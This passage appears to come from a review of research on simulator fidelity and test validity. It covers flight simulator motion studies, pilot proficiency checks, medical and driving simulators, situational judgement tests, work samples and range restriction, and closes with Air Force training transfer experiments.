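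As a further check, Koonce calculated the weights from one observer's record of each flight and applied them to the other observer's record. The correlations with the airplane score were then 0.612 for no motion, 0.615 for sustained motion and 0.506 for washout, so the advantage of sustained motion over no motion disappeared. Sustained motion still predicted the observers' ratings much better than washout did, with correlations of 0.716 and 0.329. Because both sets of records covered the same pilots on the same flights, this check addresses chance differences between observers but not chance differences between the groups of pilots.

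The experiment provides stronger evidence that a simulator without motion can predict performance in flight moderately well. It gives no sign that the most realistic motion improved the prediction.

### Why realistic motion might make a test worse

Washout motion brought average scores in the simulator closer to those in the airplane. On the instrument manoeuvres, the washout group had an average error score of 3.56 in both the second simulator flight and the airplane, while the sustained-motion group averaged 3.90 in the simulator and 4.20 in the airplane. Yet the correlation between simulator and airplane scores was 0.51 for washout and 0.81 for sustained motion. Choosing the setting with the closest averages would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest correlation.

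Koonce explains this by vertigo. Pilots flying on instruments sometimes feel that they are in a different position from the one their instruments show, and how badly this affects a given pilot changes from day to day. Washout motion recreates the conflict because the cabin returns to level while the instruments still show a bank. This is realistic, but a pilot who becomes disoriented in the simulator one day may be fine in the airplane on another. Koonce therefore suggests that more faithful motion may bring the variability of real flight into the simulator, although avoiding that variability was one of the reasons to use a simulator.

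Any realistic feature of a test adds information about the candidates if it causes trouble for the same people every time, but adds noise if it causes trouble for different people on different days. For example, a simulator that produces gusts of wind at random moments will give some candidates an easier landing than others, so an examiner who wants wind in the test should give everyone the same gusts.

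Inconsistency in the simulator does not fully explain Koonce's own results, though. The washout group was the least consistent between its two simulator flights, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.82 for sustained motion. But a predictive correlation shrinks only with the square root of the test's reliability. If inconsistency were the only cause, the correlation between simulator and airplane performance should have dropped from 0.72 with sustained motion to about 0.64 with washout and 0.70 with no motion. The actual correlations were 0.49 and 0.48. The no-motion result is harder to explain, since those pilots were almost as consistent in the simulator as the sustained-motion group.

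Koonce also suggests that pilots used the tilt of the cabin to feel which way the airplane was leaning, because frosted panels covered the simulator's windows and left them no view outside. If so, an unrealistic cue gave pilots information that they get by other means in the airplane, which would be psychological fidelity without physical fidelity. But then sustained motion should have helped most on the visual manoeuvres. Its advantage was larger on the instrument manoeuvres, where pilots cannot see the horizon in the airplane either. Neither explanation deserves much weight until someone repeats the result.

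In every group, the simulator predicted the visual manoeuvres worst. One possible reason is that the simulator had no outside view, so pilots had to fly these manoeuvres on instruments, which made them a different task. Another is that the observers in the airplane marked them less consistently. The two observers' scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 on the instrument manoeuvres but only 0.49 to 0.67 on the visual ones, partly because they judged the nose against the horizon from different seats. Correcting for their disagreement gives some idea of how much each reason matters. In the washout group, the corrected correlations between simulator and airplane scores are 0.48 for visual and 0.53 for instrument manoeuvres, so inconsistent marking accounts for most of the gap. In the sustained-motion group they are 0.58 and 0.83, so most of the gap remains and the missing view is a likelier cause.

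The simulator predicted performance better than two cheaper measures, logged flight hours and pilots' confidence ratings. Total logged hours had no significant relationship with performance. Pilots rated their confidence in each manoeuvre before each flight. These ratings were highly reliable, hardly changing from day to day, but their average correlation with performance was only about 0.26 in the simulator and 0.22 in the airplane.

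Koonce warned that the correlations would probably be lower among airline or military pilots. A correlation depends on how much the people tested differ, and they differ a great deal when the group includes both active instructors and people who have barely flown in years. If an airline tested only proficient captains, the same simulator and booklet might barely predict who will fly best.

### When one airplane check does not predict the next

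Three decades later, Taylor and colleagues got a far less encouraging result at the same university. Each of their 75 pilots took one instrument proficiency check in a desktop device, a certified training device or an airplane, and a second check in an airplane within two weeks. A different instructor gave the second check, without knowing where the pilot had taken the first or how it had gone. The pilots agreed not to fly on instruments between the two checks.

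| | Passed second check | Failed second check | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed first check | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Failed first check | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 75 |

Of the pilots who passed the first check, 58 percent passed the second. Of those who failed the first, 55 percent passed the second. The correlation for a table like this is called phi, and here it is

(14 × 23 − 10 × 28) ÷ √(24 × 51 × 42 × 33) ≈ 0.03

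With 75 pilots, the margin of error is about ±0.23, so the data are consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. Recording only a pass or a fail explains some of the shortfall, because it treats a pilot who barely passed the same as one who flew perfectly, but it doesn't explain all of it. If the underlying performances had correlated at 0.647, as they did on Koonce's repeated airplane flights, phi would have been about 0.4 even with pass/fail scoring.

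The two studies measured flying differently. Koonce averaged 129 items from each of two observers, so one bad moment had little effect on a pilot's total. In the later study, one instructor decided whether the pilot met the standard, so a single lapse could change the result for a pilot near the borderline. Learning may have further distorted the results. Twenty-eight pilots failed the first check and passed the second, while only ten did the reverse. Taylor and colleagues suggest that some of the failures came from unfamiliarity, since few of the pilots had flown the devices or this type of airplane before the study. If some pilots adapted faster than others, the first check would have measured familiarity as well as skill.

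The table pools all three groups, including the 25 pilots who took both checks in an airplane, and the paper gives no separate table for each group. The table therefore cannot show whether a desktop check predicts an airplane check any worse than another airplane check does, so it is not evidence against desktop devices. Even separate tables would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way.

If two airplane checks of the same pilot agree no more often than chance, even a perfect simulator could not predict the result of an airplane check. Whether a pilot was legally current seems to have predicted the second check slightly better than the first check did. Of the 14 pilots whose currency had lapsed two to five years earlier, 5 passed the second check, compared with 37 of the other 61. With so few lapsed pilots, this difference could also be due to chance.

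Taylor and colleagues based their conclusion on pass rates instead:

| Where the pilot took the first check | Passed first check | Passed second check, in an airplane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 6 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Certified training device | 9 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Desktop device | 9 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

The researchers found no significant differences between the groups and called this compelling evidence for allowing checks in desktop devices. But with 25 pilots per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The pass rate on the first check was 12 percentage points higher in the desktop device than in the airplane, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 points lower to 37 points higher. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the device would pass an extra 37 pilots in every hundred, which a regulator would presumably object to.

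The pass rates on the second check are even less relevant. They measure a training effect, whether taking the first check in a device left pilots better or worse prepared for the airplane. They would be the same if the desktop check had passed and failed pilots at random.

The paper also seems to have swapped its two chi-square values, which measure how much the pass rates of the three groups differ. It gives 0.32 for the first check and 1.1 for the second, but the counts in the table produce the reverse. Neither value is close to significant, so the swap doesn't affect the conclusion.

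### Do expensive simulators predict better?

Noble claims that cheap simulators are best for teaching beginners, while expensive, realistic ones predict how experts will fly. If so, a regulator could reasonably approve a desktop device for practice but require a more realistic simulator for checks, even if pilots learn equally well in both.

Noble offers weak support for the claim, which rests on three works from 1972 to 1989: a chapter in an engineering guide, a report on simulators for maintenance training and a book on training design. The main example, the study of airmen learning to refuel fighters, shows that a device can teach a task without predicting performance on it. But the study used only one device, so it cannot compare cheap devices with expensive ones.

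The same airmen also learned to refuel a large cargo plane, the C-5. Nobody could determine the trainer's predictive validity for the C-5, because everyone who qualified in the trainer also qualified in the air, and so did everyone who had not used it. Noble acknowledges this, but he contradicts it earlier by giving the validity as 100 percent, based only on the airmen who had qualified in the trainer.

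Noble also credits Koonce with showing that realistic motion matters to expert pilots but has no value for novices, though Koonce tested no novices. Among the qualified pilots tested, the simulator predicted performance in the airplane about equally well with washout motion (0.49) and without motion (0.48). This result is evidence against Noble's claim, and the comparison is the closest these experiments come to a fair test of it, because every group had the same cabin, instruments and observers' booklet.

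This test is too narrow to settle Noble's claim, which remains a plausible guess for now. Motion is only one of the features that make a simulator expensive, and a wide view of the outside world might well have improved the poor predictions for the visual manoeuvres. A proper test would need both cheap and expensive simulators, enough pilots to compare correlations and at least two airplane flights per pilot. Taylor and colleagues had the devices, but they tested too few pilots and their check was too unreliable.

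### Predicting who will pass on the rifle range

Live-fire qualification uses ammunition and range time, so the US Army has had a practical reason to predict its results from a simulated test. Monte Smith and Joseph Hagman studied this for the Army Research Institute around 2000. Soldiers shot at targets with a laser fitted to the rifle, and the researchers related their scores to their live-fire results. They aimed to turn a soldier's score on the device into a probability of qualifying, which is more useful to a sergeant than a correlation.

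Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 70 percent of soldiers qualify and that device scores correlate at 0.5 with live-fire scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chances of qualifying are as follows:

| Device score | Chance of qualifying |
| --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations below average | 29% |
| One below | 51% |
| Average | 73% |
| One above | 88% |
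| Two above | 96% |

A unit could use these odds to send its better shots straight to the range and give the others more practice. It could not replace the range with the device, because half of the soldiers who scored one standard deviation below average on the device would have qualified on the range, and failing them would be seriously unfair. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be high enough to decide who needs more practice but far too low to decide who fails.

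Wind on the range adds noise to soldiers' scores because it blows differently for each group, so a device without wind loses little. Recoil, however, adds information, because a soldier who flinches in anticipation of the kick will probably do so every time. A laser that produces no kick may never reveal the flinch.

### Comparing speeds and control movements

Researchers who validate driving simulators usually ask whether people behave the same way in them as on the road, and they popularized the terms "absolute validity" and "relative validity". In a Dutch study from 1982, Blaauw had experienced and inexperienced drivers drive both a real car and a simulator that did not move. They controlled their speed similarly in both. They steered less accurately in the simulator, probably because they could not feel the car drift sideways, but the differences between conditions went in the same direction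 as on the road. The simulator also separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than the real car did.

That last result has two possible explanations. The simulator may have removed distractions that hide differences in skill, which would make it well suited to a driving test. Or experienced drivers may have been better at coping without the usual sensations, a skill no one needs on the road. Settling this would require comparing individual drivers' simulator scores with their later driving.

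In a 2002 Australian study, Godley, Triggs and Fildes tested whether a simulator could show the effect of rumble strips painted across the road. Drivers slowed down for the strips in much the same pattern in the simulator and in a real car, but their speeds were generally different. The simulator therefore had relative but not absolute validity for this purpose.

Different people drove the simulator and the car, so the study could not compare anyone's ranking in the two and does not show whether the simulator could identify dangerous drivers. A 2019 review of driving simulator research by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon found that validity varied from one measure to another, and that more elaborate simulators were not necessarily more valid.

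Experiments can also compare how people control a vehicle, not only how well they do it. Zaal, Pool and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Multimodal Pilot Pitch Control Behavior Between Simulated and Real Flight*, had seven experienced pilots do the same task in a simulator at Delft University of Technology and in a Cessna Citation jet. A small display showed how far the nose was above or below its target, and the pilot had to keep this error near zero while a computer moved the target and secretly nudged the airplane's controls. The target's movements and the nudges were each a mixture of ten waves. The two mixtures used different frequencies, so the researchers could estimate how much of a pilot's response came from what the pilot saw and how much from what the pilot felt.

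The hard part of such a study is keeping everything except motion the same. Zaal and colleagues matched the delay of the two displays and the forces on the two control sticks, and in flight the pilot wore a hood that hid everything but the display. The pilots also flew the *simulated* airplane from the seat of the real one, once on the ground and once in the air while a safety pilot was in charge of the jet. Any difference between these runs and those in the motionless simulator had to come from the equipment or the surroundings. The researchers found that the display and the stick had small effects and motion had much larger ones.

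With more realistic motion, the pilots corrected the nudges better. They also relied less on watching how fast the error on the display was changing, presumably because they could feel the airplane start to move. Their behavior was closest to real flight when the simulator reproduced the rotation of the nose in full, along with weakened versions of two vertical movements. The first occurs because the pilot sits 3.2 metres ahead of the airplane's center of gravity and is lifted whenever the nose rises. The second is the rise of the whole airplane as its wings produce more lift. The pilots' behavior was less like real flight when the simulator reproduced the first movement exactly and left out the second.

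These findings don't necessarily conflict with Koonce's, because the two experiments measured different things. Zaal and colleagues compared typical behavior. Realistic motion can make everyone fly more as they would in the air without making it easier to tell good pilots from bad ones. The tasks also differed. Feeling a disturbance early helps a lot when the task is to counteract it, whereas instrument pilots learn to distrust what they feel.

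Comparing control movements provides a measure of psychological fidelity that is separate from the test scores. The next step would be to test whether simulator scores are less accurate for the pilots whose technique changes most between the simulator and the airplane. If they are, examiners could use differences in technique to identify which scores to distrust. Seven pilots are far too few for that test, and all of them flew the simulator before the airplane, so practice may account for some of the differences in their technique.

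## Simulator scores compared with later performance on the job

A check flight within two weeks of the simulator test is a convenient criterion, but airlines care about the hundreds of flights that follow. Medical researchers and employers have compared simulator scores with how the same people later performed at work. Job performance is closer to what testers want to predict, but these researchers and employers have much less control over it than Koonce had over ten manoeuvres in one airplane.

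### Clinicians in simulators and with patients

Ryan Brydges and colleagues searched the medical literature up to February 2013 for studies that scored health professionals or trainees in a simulation and linked the scores to results with real patients. Out of 11,628 articles, they found 33 such studies, with 1,203 participants. Most of the studies included doctors in postgraduate training. The researchers pooled the correlations for three kinds of workplace result:

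| Workplace result | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What clinicians did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long they took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to patients | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

The figure of 0.51 is close to the average correlation of about 0.58 between Koonce's simulator and airplane flights, but it averages very different results. The studies averaged about 36 participants each. If the true correlation were the same in all of them, chance alone would have given an interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.56. The actual interval is more than twice as wide, which implies that the true correlation depends heavily on the simulator and the task. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the true values lie between 0.2 and 0.7. A hospital therefore can't assume that scores on its own simulator have a correlation of 0.51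 with later performance on the job. The average also doesn't show whether more realistic simulators predict better, because it combines different simulators.

The correlation with patient outcomes could be lower even if the simulators missed nothing, because a clinician's skill affects patients only through what the clinician does, and outcomes also depend on the illness and the rest of the team. If clinicians' behaviour correlates with outcomes at 0.47, a simulator that correlates with behaviour at 0.51 should correlate with outcomes at 0.51 × 0.47, or about 0.24. With only five studies, though, the true figure could be zero. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) found a similar drop in research on training, where requiring trainees to reach a set standard had a large effect on their skill but only small effects on their behaviour in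 practice and on patients.

Some of the 33 studies mixed people at different stages of their careers, which can inflate a correlation. Suppose that ten students average 50 points both in a simulator and on the ward, and ten surgeons average 80 in both. Within each group, the two sets of scores each have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated. Across all twenty people, the correlation is still 0.69. It comes entirely from the difference between students and surgeons, which was already known, so the simulator scores don't help predict which surgeons will perform better on the ward.

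Many researchers validate medical simulators by showing that experts outscore novices. *Simulation-based assessments in health professional education* (2016), a review of 21 studies, cites this as evidence for all three virtual reality systems it covers. It also reports that more experienced doctors got lower marks when actors playing patients filled in checklists, possibly because these doctors needed less information to reach a decision. Even if the encounters were realistic, the checklists rewarded doctors for asking about everything.

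Few studies seem to compare simulator scores with performance on real patients. Brydges and colleagues found their 33 studies at around the same time as a team with many of the same members, including Brydges, counted more than 400 articles on assessment with technology-enhanced simulation in the health professions. The two searches had different rules, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Only two of the 33 studies reported evidence on response process, which includes whether candidates think and act in the test as its designers intended. Such evidence would show psychological fidelity directly.

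Reliability is also a problem. One research group in the 2016 review estimated that a test with high-fidelity manikins needs 10 to 12 scenarios and three or four raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common minimum for high-stakes exams. Another group ran ten scenarios with two raters and got only 0.57. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single scenario in the second test had a reliability of about 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take about 30 scenarios. Adding scenarios helped more than adding raters, as one would expect if doctors' performance varies a lot from case to case.

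Brydges and colleagues concluded that simulations with established evidence might replace workplace assessment for some procedural skills. They identified three assessment tools with large pooled correlations, which is a reasonable case for those tools but not for simulated assessment in general. The case for the three tools is stronger because workplace assessment is less reliable when one trainee gets an easy patient and another a hard one.

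### Written scenarios and live exercises

Employers have studied simulations that are much cheaper than a manikin. In 1990, Stephan Motowidlo, Marvin Dunnette and Gary Carter gave about 120 managers written descriptions of work situations, each with several possible responses. The managers chose the responses they would be most and least likely to make. Their scores correlated with their supervisors' ratings at 0.28 to 0.37. In a follow-up, *Further studies of the low-fidelity simulation* (1993), Motowidlo and Tippins found an average correlation of 0.25. Psychologists now call this type of exercise a situational judgement test.

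How much a situational judgement test simulates the job is debatable. *The effects of predictor method factors on selection outcomes* (Lievens and Sackett, 2017), a review of how the features of selection tests affect their validity, describes an experiment by Krumm and colleagues in which people answered the questions without seeing the situations. They could still solve up to 70 percent of them. If the question is what to do about an angry colleague, "listen calmly" is probably right whatever the colleague is angry about. Part of the test's predictive power may therefore come from general knowledge of how to behave at work, which would make the test more a sign of job performance than a sample of it.

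The usual high-fidelity alternative is an assessment centre, a set of live exercises, such as role-plays, that trained assessors mark. Lievens and Patterson (2011), in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations*, compared an assessment centre with a written judgement test and a knowledge test in 196 applicants for advanced medical training. All three predicted job performance. Adding either the judgement test or the live exercises to the knowledge test improved the prediction, as did adding the live exercises to the judgement test.

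According to *Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011), a blog post about the study, the live exercises explained only a few more percentage points of the variance, notably in non-cognitive qualities such as empathy. The post concludes that employers can sometimes do without the extra fidelity if they design the cheaper test well.

Adding live exercises to a written test can be worthwhile even if they explain only a few more percentage points of the variance in job performance. Suppose the written test correlates with performance at 0.40, so it explains 16 percent of the variance, and the exercises raise this to 19 percent, for a combined correlation of about 0.44. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, the average performance of those hired rises from 0.56 to 0.61 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. That gain might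 justify a day of role-plays for doctors, who will treat thousands of patients, but perhaps not for seasonal shop staff.

Lievens and Patterson also tested how the three measures were related. Factual knowledge was related to job performance only through the judgement test, while the judgement test was related to performance both through the live exercises and directly. This fits the idea that a doctor has to know the facts, then work out what they imply for a situation, and then act on that judgement. But correlations alone can't confirm this causal order, because another factor, such as diligence, could raise all of the scores.

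The comparison also can't isolate the effect of realism, because the tests differed in content. Live exercises probably require more empathy than a written test does, so what they added may have come from covering a different skill. Other evidence suggests that such differences in content are common. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* (2016) compares the two methods as predictors of managers' salary growth at a large utility company, and finds that they seemed to measure different things. Lievens and De Coete (2012), in *Simulations*, accept that psychologists don't know exactly what either kind of simulation measures.

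### What candidates see and how they respond

A test can be realistic in what it shows candidates, which psychologists call stimulus fidelity, or in how it lets them answer, which they call response fidelity. A written judgement test has little of either and a role-play has a lot of both, so comparing the two tests doesn't show which kind of fidelity matters. A few experiments have changed one kind and held the other constant.

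Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Video-Based Versus Written Situational Judgment Tests*, compared filmed and written versions of a test. In 2000, applicants to medical and dental school watched filmed scenes as part of their admission exam. The film froze at an important moment, and they had 25 seconds to pick an answer. For the 2003 exam, the researchers turned the scenes into text, keeping the same dialogue and scoring key. The film version went to 1,159 students and the written version to 1,750. The study compared scores on each version with students' later grades in courses that involved dealing with people.

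| | Film | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with grades in interpersonal courses | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with cognitive test scores | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Average score out of 30 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Applicants' rating of the test's relevance | 3.41 | 3.44 |

Beyond what the cognitive tests explained, the film version explained 11 percent of the variance in interpersonal grades and the written version explained none. Average scores on the two versions were almost identical, and applicants thought them equally relevant to medical school, so neither comparison would have revealed the difference in how well they predicted grades.

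The most likely explanation is that the written version left out tone of voice and body language. People who are good with others rely on these cues, so removing them took away much of what separates good performers from bad ones. Kozlowski and DeShon's theory would predict this. Scores on the written version also correlated more with cognitive ability, presumably because it was partly a reading test.

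This is some of the best evidence that realism can improve prediction, but Lievens and Sackett compared applicants from different years instead of assigning them to versions at random, and they measured course grades, not job performance. The two groups did have similar demographics. Lievens and Sackett (2012) partly addressed the lack of job performance data in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*. They followed 723 medical students and found that a filmed judgement test taken at admission predicted their performance as interns seven years later and as employed doctors nine years later.

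Lievens, De Corte and Westerveld (2015), in *Understanding the building blocks of selection procedures*, showed filmed situations to 208 applicants for police jobs and compared written answers with answers that the applicants acted out. The acted answers better predicted performance as a police trainee a year later. They also depended less on cognitive ability and more on extraversion, though most of these differences were not large. The link with extraversion is hard to interpret because outgoing recruits may be better at police work, or instructors may like them more.

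In their 2017 review, Lievens and Sackett concluded that both kinds of realism raise validity only when the test is meant to measure interpersonal skills. When Edwards and Arthur changed a knowledge test from multiple choice to written answers, it predicted about equally well. Putting ability questions into a business setting, with matching graphs and tables, made them less reliable. By contrast, asking how people behave at work raises the average correlation between personality questionnaires and job performance from about 0.11 to 0.24. Adding "at work" hardly makes a questionnaire look more like a job, but it makes people describe the behaviour that the employer wants to predict.

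A role-player who reacts naturally to each candidate is more realistic than one who follows a script, but also gives each candidate a slightly different test, a problem that film avoids. Research on job interviews suggests that such differences weaken prediction. Interviews predict job performance better when interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers the same way, although beyond a certain point more structure adds little. Even careful attempts to write equivalent versions of a live exercise have produced versions that rank candidates differently.

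Most of this research concerns fairly simple tests. Weekley, Hawkes and colleagues (2015), in *Low-Fidelity Simulations*, noted that employers had moved to multimedia and game-like assessments while researchers were still mainly studying text-based ones. Applicants prefer the newer formats, but the film experiment showed that applicants' opinions are weak evidence of validity.

### Why the estimates for work samples fell

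In a work sample test, candidates do actual tasks from the job, as when an electrician wires a panel or a typist types a letter. If realism improves prediction, these tests should be among the best predictors of job performance, and psychologists long thought they were. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported an average validity of 0.54 for work sample tests, slightly higher than for tests of cognitive ability.

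Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, went back to the original studies and found a much lower average correlation with job performance, 0.26 across 54 studies and more than 10,000 people. Correcting for unreliable measures of job performance raised it to 0.33.

Nobody can say exactly why the earlier figure was so high, because Hunter and Hunter did not list the studies they used. But Roth and colleagues found several faults in the older literature, especially in the 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino, who proposed the theory of point-to-point correspondence. Asher and Sciarrino counted some written knowledge tests and judgement tests as work samples, and included studies that compared only the best and worst thirds of workers. Leaving out the middle third makes the sample more varied, which would raise a true correlation of 0.26 to about 0.31.

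The most serious fault was contamination. In some studies, the supervisors who rated people's job performance had also given them the test or knew their scores. Six correlations from such studies averaged 0.69. A supervisor who has just watched someone fail a welding test will find it hard to forget this when rating the person's welding on the job, so the correlation partly measures the supervisor's agreement with their own earlier judgment.

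After excluding contaminated studies, Roth and colleagues looked for conditions in which work samples did better, but found no clear trend with job complexity and little difference between military and civilian work. Studies published up to 1982 had a higher average correlation than later ones (0.31 compared with 0.25). Work samples added only 0.06 to the validity of cognitive tests, though this figure is uncertain because they couldn't correct for differences in how employers had selected the workers.

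### Range restriction

Researchers usually have performance data only for people who were hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, they all have fairly high scores, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Suppose a test would correlate with performance at 0.50 if an employer hired everyone. The correlation among those hired is about 0.33 if the employer hires only the top half on the test and about 0.23 if it hires only the top tenth, even though the test is equally good in each case.

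Researchers can undo this with a formula. If *r* is the correlation among those hired, and *U* is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by that among those hired, then

correlation among applicants = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Hiring the top half gives a *U* of about 1.67, which turns 0.33 back into 0.50.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had misapplied the formula that corrects for range restriction for decades, though the formula itself is sound. In about 80 percent of validity studies, researchers give the test to current employees, whom the company hired using something else, such as an interview. Hiring this way narrows the range of test scores only slightly. Even if the interview correlates with the test at 0.5 and the company hired the top 30 percent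 of applicants, the standard deviation of test scores among employees is still 90 percent of what it was among all applicants.

Earlier reviewers calculated *U* from the few studies of real applicants, where it was large, and applied it to all the studies. For example, in one review of cognitive tests in Europe, the average observed correlation was 0.29. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.62. But the estimates of *U* came from 20 of the 120 studies, and 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees.

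Sackett and colleagues recalculated the averages without corrections that they couldn't justify. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the results with the standard estimates from 1998:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation between studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
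| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Situational judgement test | none | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The lower figure for work samples, 0.33, comes from Roth and colleagues and reflects cleaner data more than the argument about range restriction. They did not correct for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues agreed with that choice because 53 of the 54 studies tested current employees. The figure may be slightly too low as a result, but the most severe restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible would raise it only to 0.36.

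Validity rises with realism across the three kinds of simulation in the table, from 0.26 for judgement tests to 0.29 for assessment centres and 0.33 for work samples. But these differences are small compared with the variation of about 0.10 between studies of the same method, so a good judgement test will often predict performance better than a mediocre work sample. Structured interviews and job knowledge tests, which don't simulate the job at all, predict performance better on average than any of the three.

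Sackett and colleagues take the revised ranking as support for samples over signs, because the methods at the top are specific to the job. That is fair as far as content goes, since a written test on wiring regulations, unlike an ability test, is about an electrician's work. But the written test looks nothing like wiring a house, so its success is evidence for relevance and not for physical fidelity. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on their paper, similarly argues that a key factor is how well the qualities a test measures match those the criterion reflects.

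The table's ranking is less secure than it looks, because each row comes from different workers in different jobs. For example, employers use assessment centres mostly for senior positions, and can only use job knowledge tests on people who have already learned the job. Some psychologists also reject the revisions. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that they depend on too many subjective decisions. However, Kulikowski is disputing the lower estimate for cognitive tests, and the case against the old figure for work samples doesn't depend on that dispute.

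### Supervisors' ratings as the criterion

Most of these studies measure job performance with supervisor ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.52 according to one meta-analysis, while other reviewers use 0.60. Agreement is lower for complex jobs. Correcting for a reliability of 0.52 raises the correlation between simulator scores and job ratings by 39 percent, while correcting for 0.60 raises it by 29 percent. Two reviewers could therefore start with the same data and reach estimates of how well a simulation predicts job performance that differ by about 7 percent.

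These corrections deal only with random disagreement, so they can't remove a bias that assessors and supervisors share. In a role-play, for example, the assessors' marks might reflect charm and nothing else relevant to the job. If both the marks and the supervisors' ratings correlate with charm at 0.5, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. This is almost exactly the observed correlation for work samples, and it would appear even if charm did nothing to improve the work.

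There is some evidence that bias shared by assessors and supervisors does not explain why work-sample tests predict supervisors' ratings. Roth and colleagues found that the tests predicted objective measures of performance about as well as they predicted the ratings, with average correlations within 0.01 of each other. Shared bias should have made the ratings easier to predict. Role-plays are more vulnerable to this bias because assessors and supervisors both have to judge how someone comes across.

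An employer could settle most of these questions by giving every applicant the same situations in writing, on film and in live exercises, hiring people without looking at the scores, and then measuring their work in a way that doesn't depend on a supervisor who has seen the scores. Few hospitals or police forces would agree to ignore the scores, because that would mean knowingly hiring people who did badly.

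## Training experiments that vary one kind of realism

Few employers would hire people at random to evaluate a test, but flying schools and medical schools can assign trainees to simulators at random. Researchers can then change one feature of a simulator, such as whether the cabin moves, and keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments have measured how well people learn rather than how well their scores predict later performance.

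### How researchers measure transfer

The usual experiment has three groups. One practises in a simulator that has the feature being tested, another in the same simulator without it, and a control group does not use the simulator. All three then do the real task. Martin (1981), in *Training Effectiveness of Platform Motion*, a review of US Air Force research, explains that the control group matters because researchers can't learn anything about the feature by comparing the two simulator groups if practice in the simulator didn't help at all. Researchers should also score trainees at the beginning and end of practice to check that they learned something in the simulator that could transfer to the real task.

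A common way to express the result is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the number of hours of real practice that each simulator hour saves:

ratio = (real hours the control group needs − real hours the simulator group needs) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose student pilots need 20 hours in the airplane to reach a set standard. If they first spend 10 hours in a fixed simulator, they need only 14 hours in the airplane, so each simulator hour saves (20 − 14) ÷ 10, or 0.6, airplane hours. With 10 hours in a moving simulator they need 13, and the ratio is 0.7. If an hour costs $300 in the airplane, $100 in the fixed simulator and $250 in the moving one, the fixed simulator saves $800 per student, while the moving one loses $400 even though it trains better. A simulator saves money only if its ratio is higher than its hourly cost divided by the airplane's.

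The ratio also depends on how long people practise. In Povenmire and Roscoe's study, it was about 1.7 after three hours in the trainer but 0.7 after eleven, so a fair comparison of two simulators requires the same amount of practice in each.

Testing people in a real airplane is expensive, and researchers can't repeat the same weather or safely cut an engine just above the runway. Many therefore give the final test in a better simulator, or in the same simulator with every feature switched on. Bürki-Cohen, Soja and Longridge (1998), in *Simulator Platform Motion*, call this quasi-transfer. It assumes that the better simulator is a fair substitute for the airplane, which is partly what the experiment is meant to test. It also favours the group that trained with the feature, because they take the test in the device they practised in. A finding of no benefit is therefore more convincing than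 a finding of benefit, provided the experiment tested enough people.

### Cockpit motion in Air Force training

In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted to replace some flying hours with simulator hours. Its new training simulator had a wide outside view and stood on six hydraulic legs that could shift the cabin along three axes and rotate it around them. Martin and Waag (1978), in *Contributions of Platform Motion to Simulator Training Effectiveness*, randomly assigned 24 student pilots to three groups of eight. Two groups had ten simulator sessions before their first flight in the T-37, a small jet trainer, one group with the platform moving and the other with it still. Instructors rated them on their first and fifth T-37 flights, and the researchers collected the routine grades of all three groups up to the first solo.

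Motion made no reliable difference in the simulator or in the air. Both simulator groups did better than the control group on the more advanced tasks, such as flying the landing pattern. The grades were therefore sensitive enough to show a large effect, but groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate effect of motion. An experiment of this size has at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

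The instructor gave the students without motion one substitute for it, shaking the control stick by hand when the simulated airplane was about to stall. This felt nothing like the shudder of a whole airplane, but it provided the same warning at the same moment.

Martin reviewed this experiment along with five others:

| Task | Pilots | Did simulator practice help in the air? | Did motion add anything in the air? |
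| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic flying | 24 | Yes | No |
| Aerobatics | 36 | On one manoeuvre of eight | No |
| The whole T-37 course | 16 | Yes | No |
| Basic flying, with a wide or narrow view | 24 | No control group | No |
| Air combat | 22 | No | No |
| Bombing | 24 | Yes | No |

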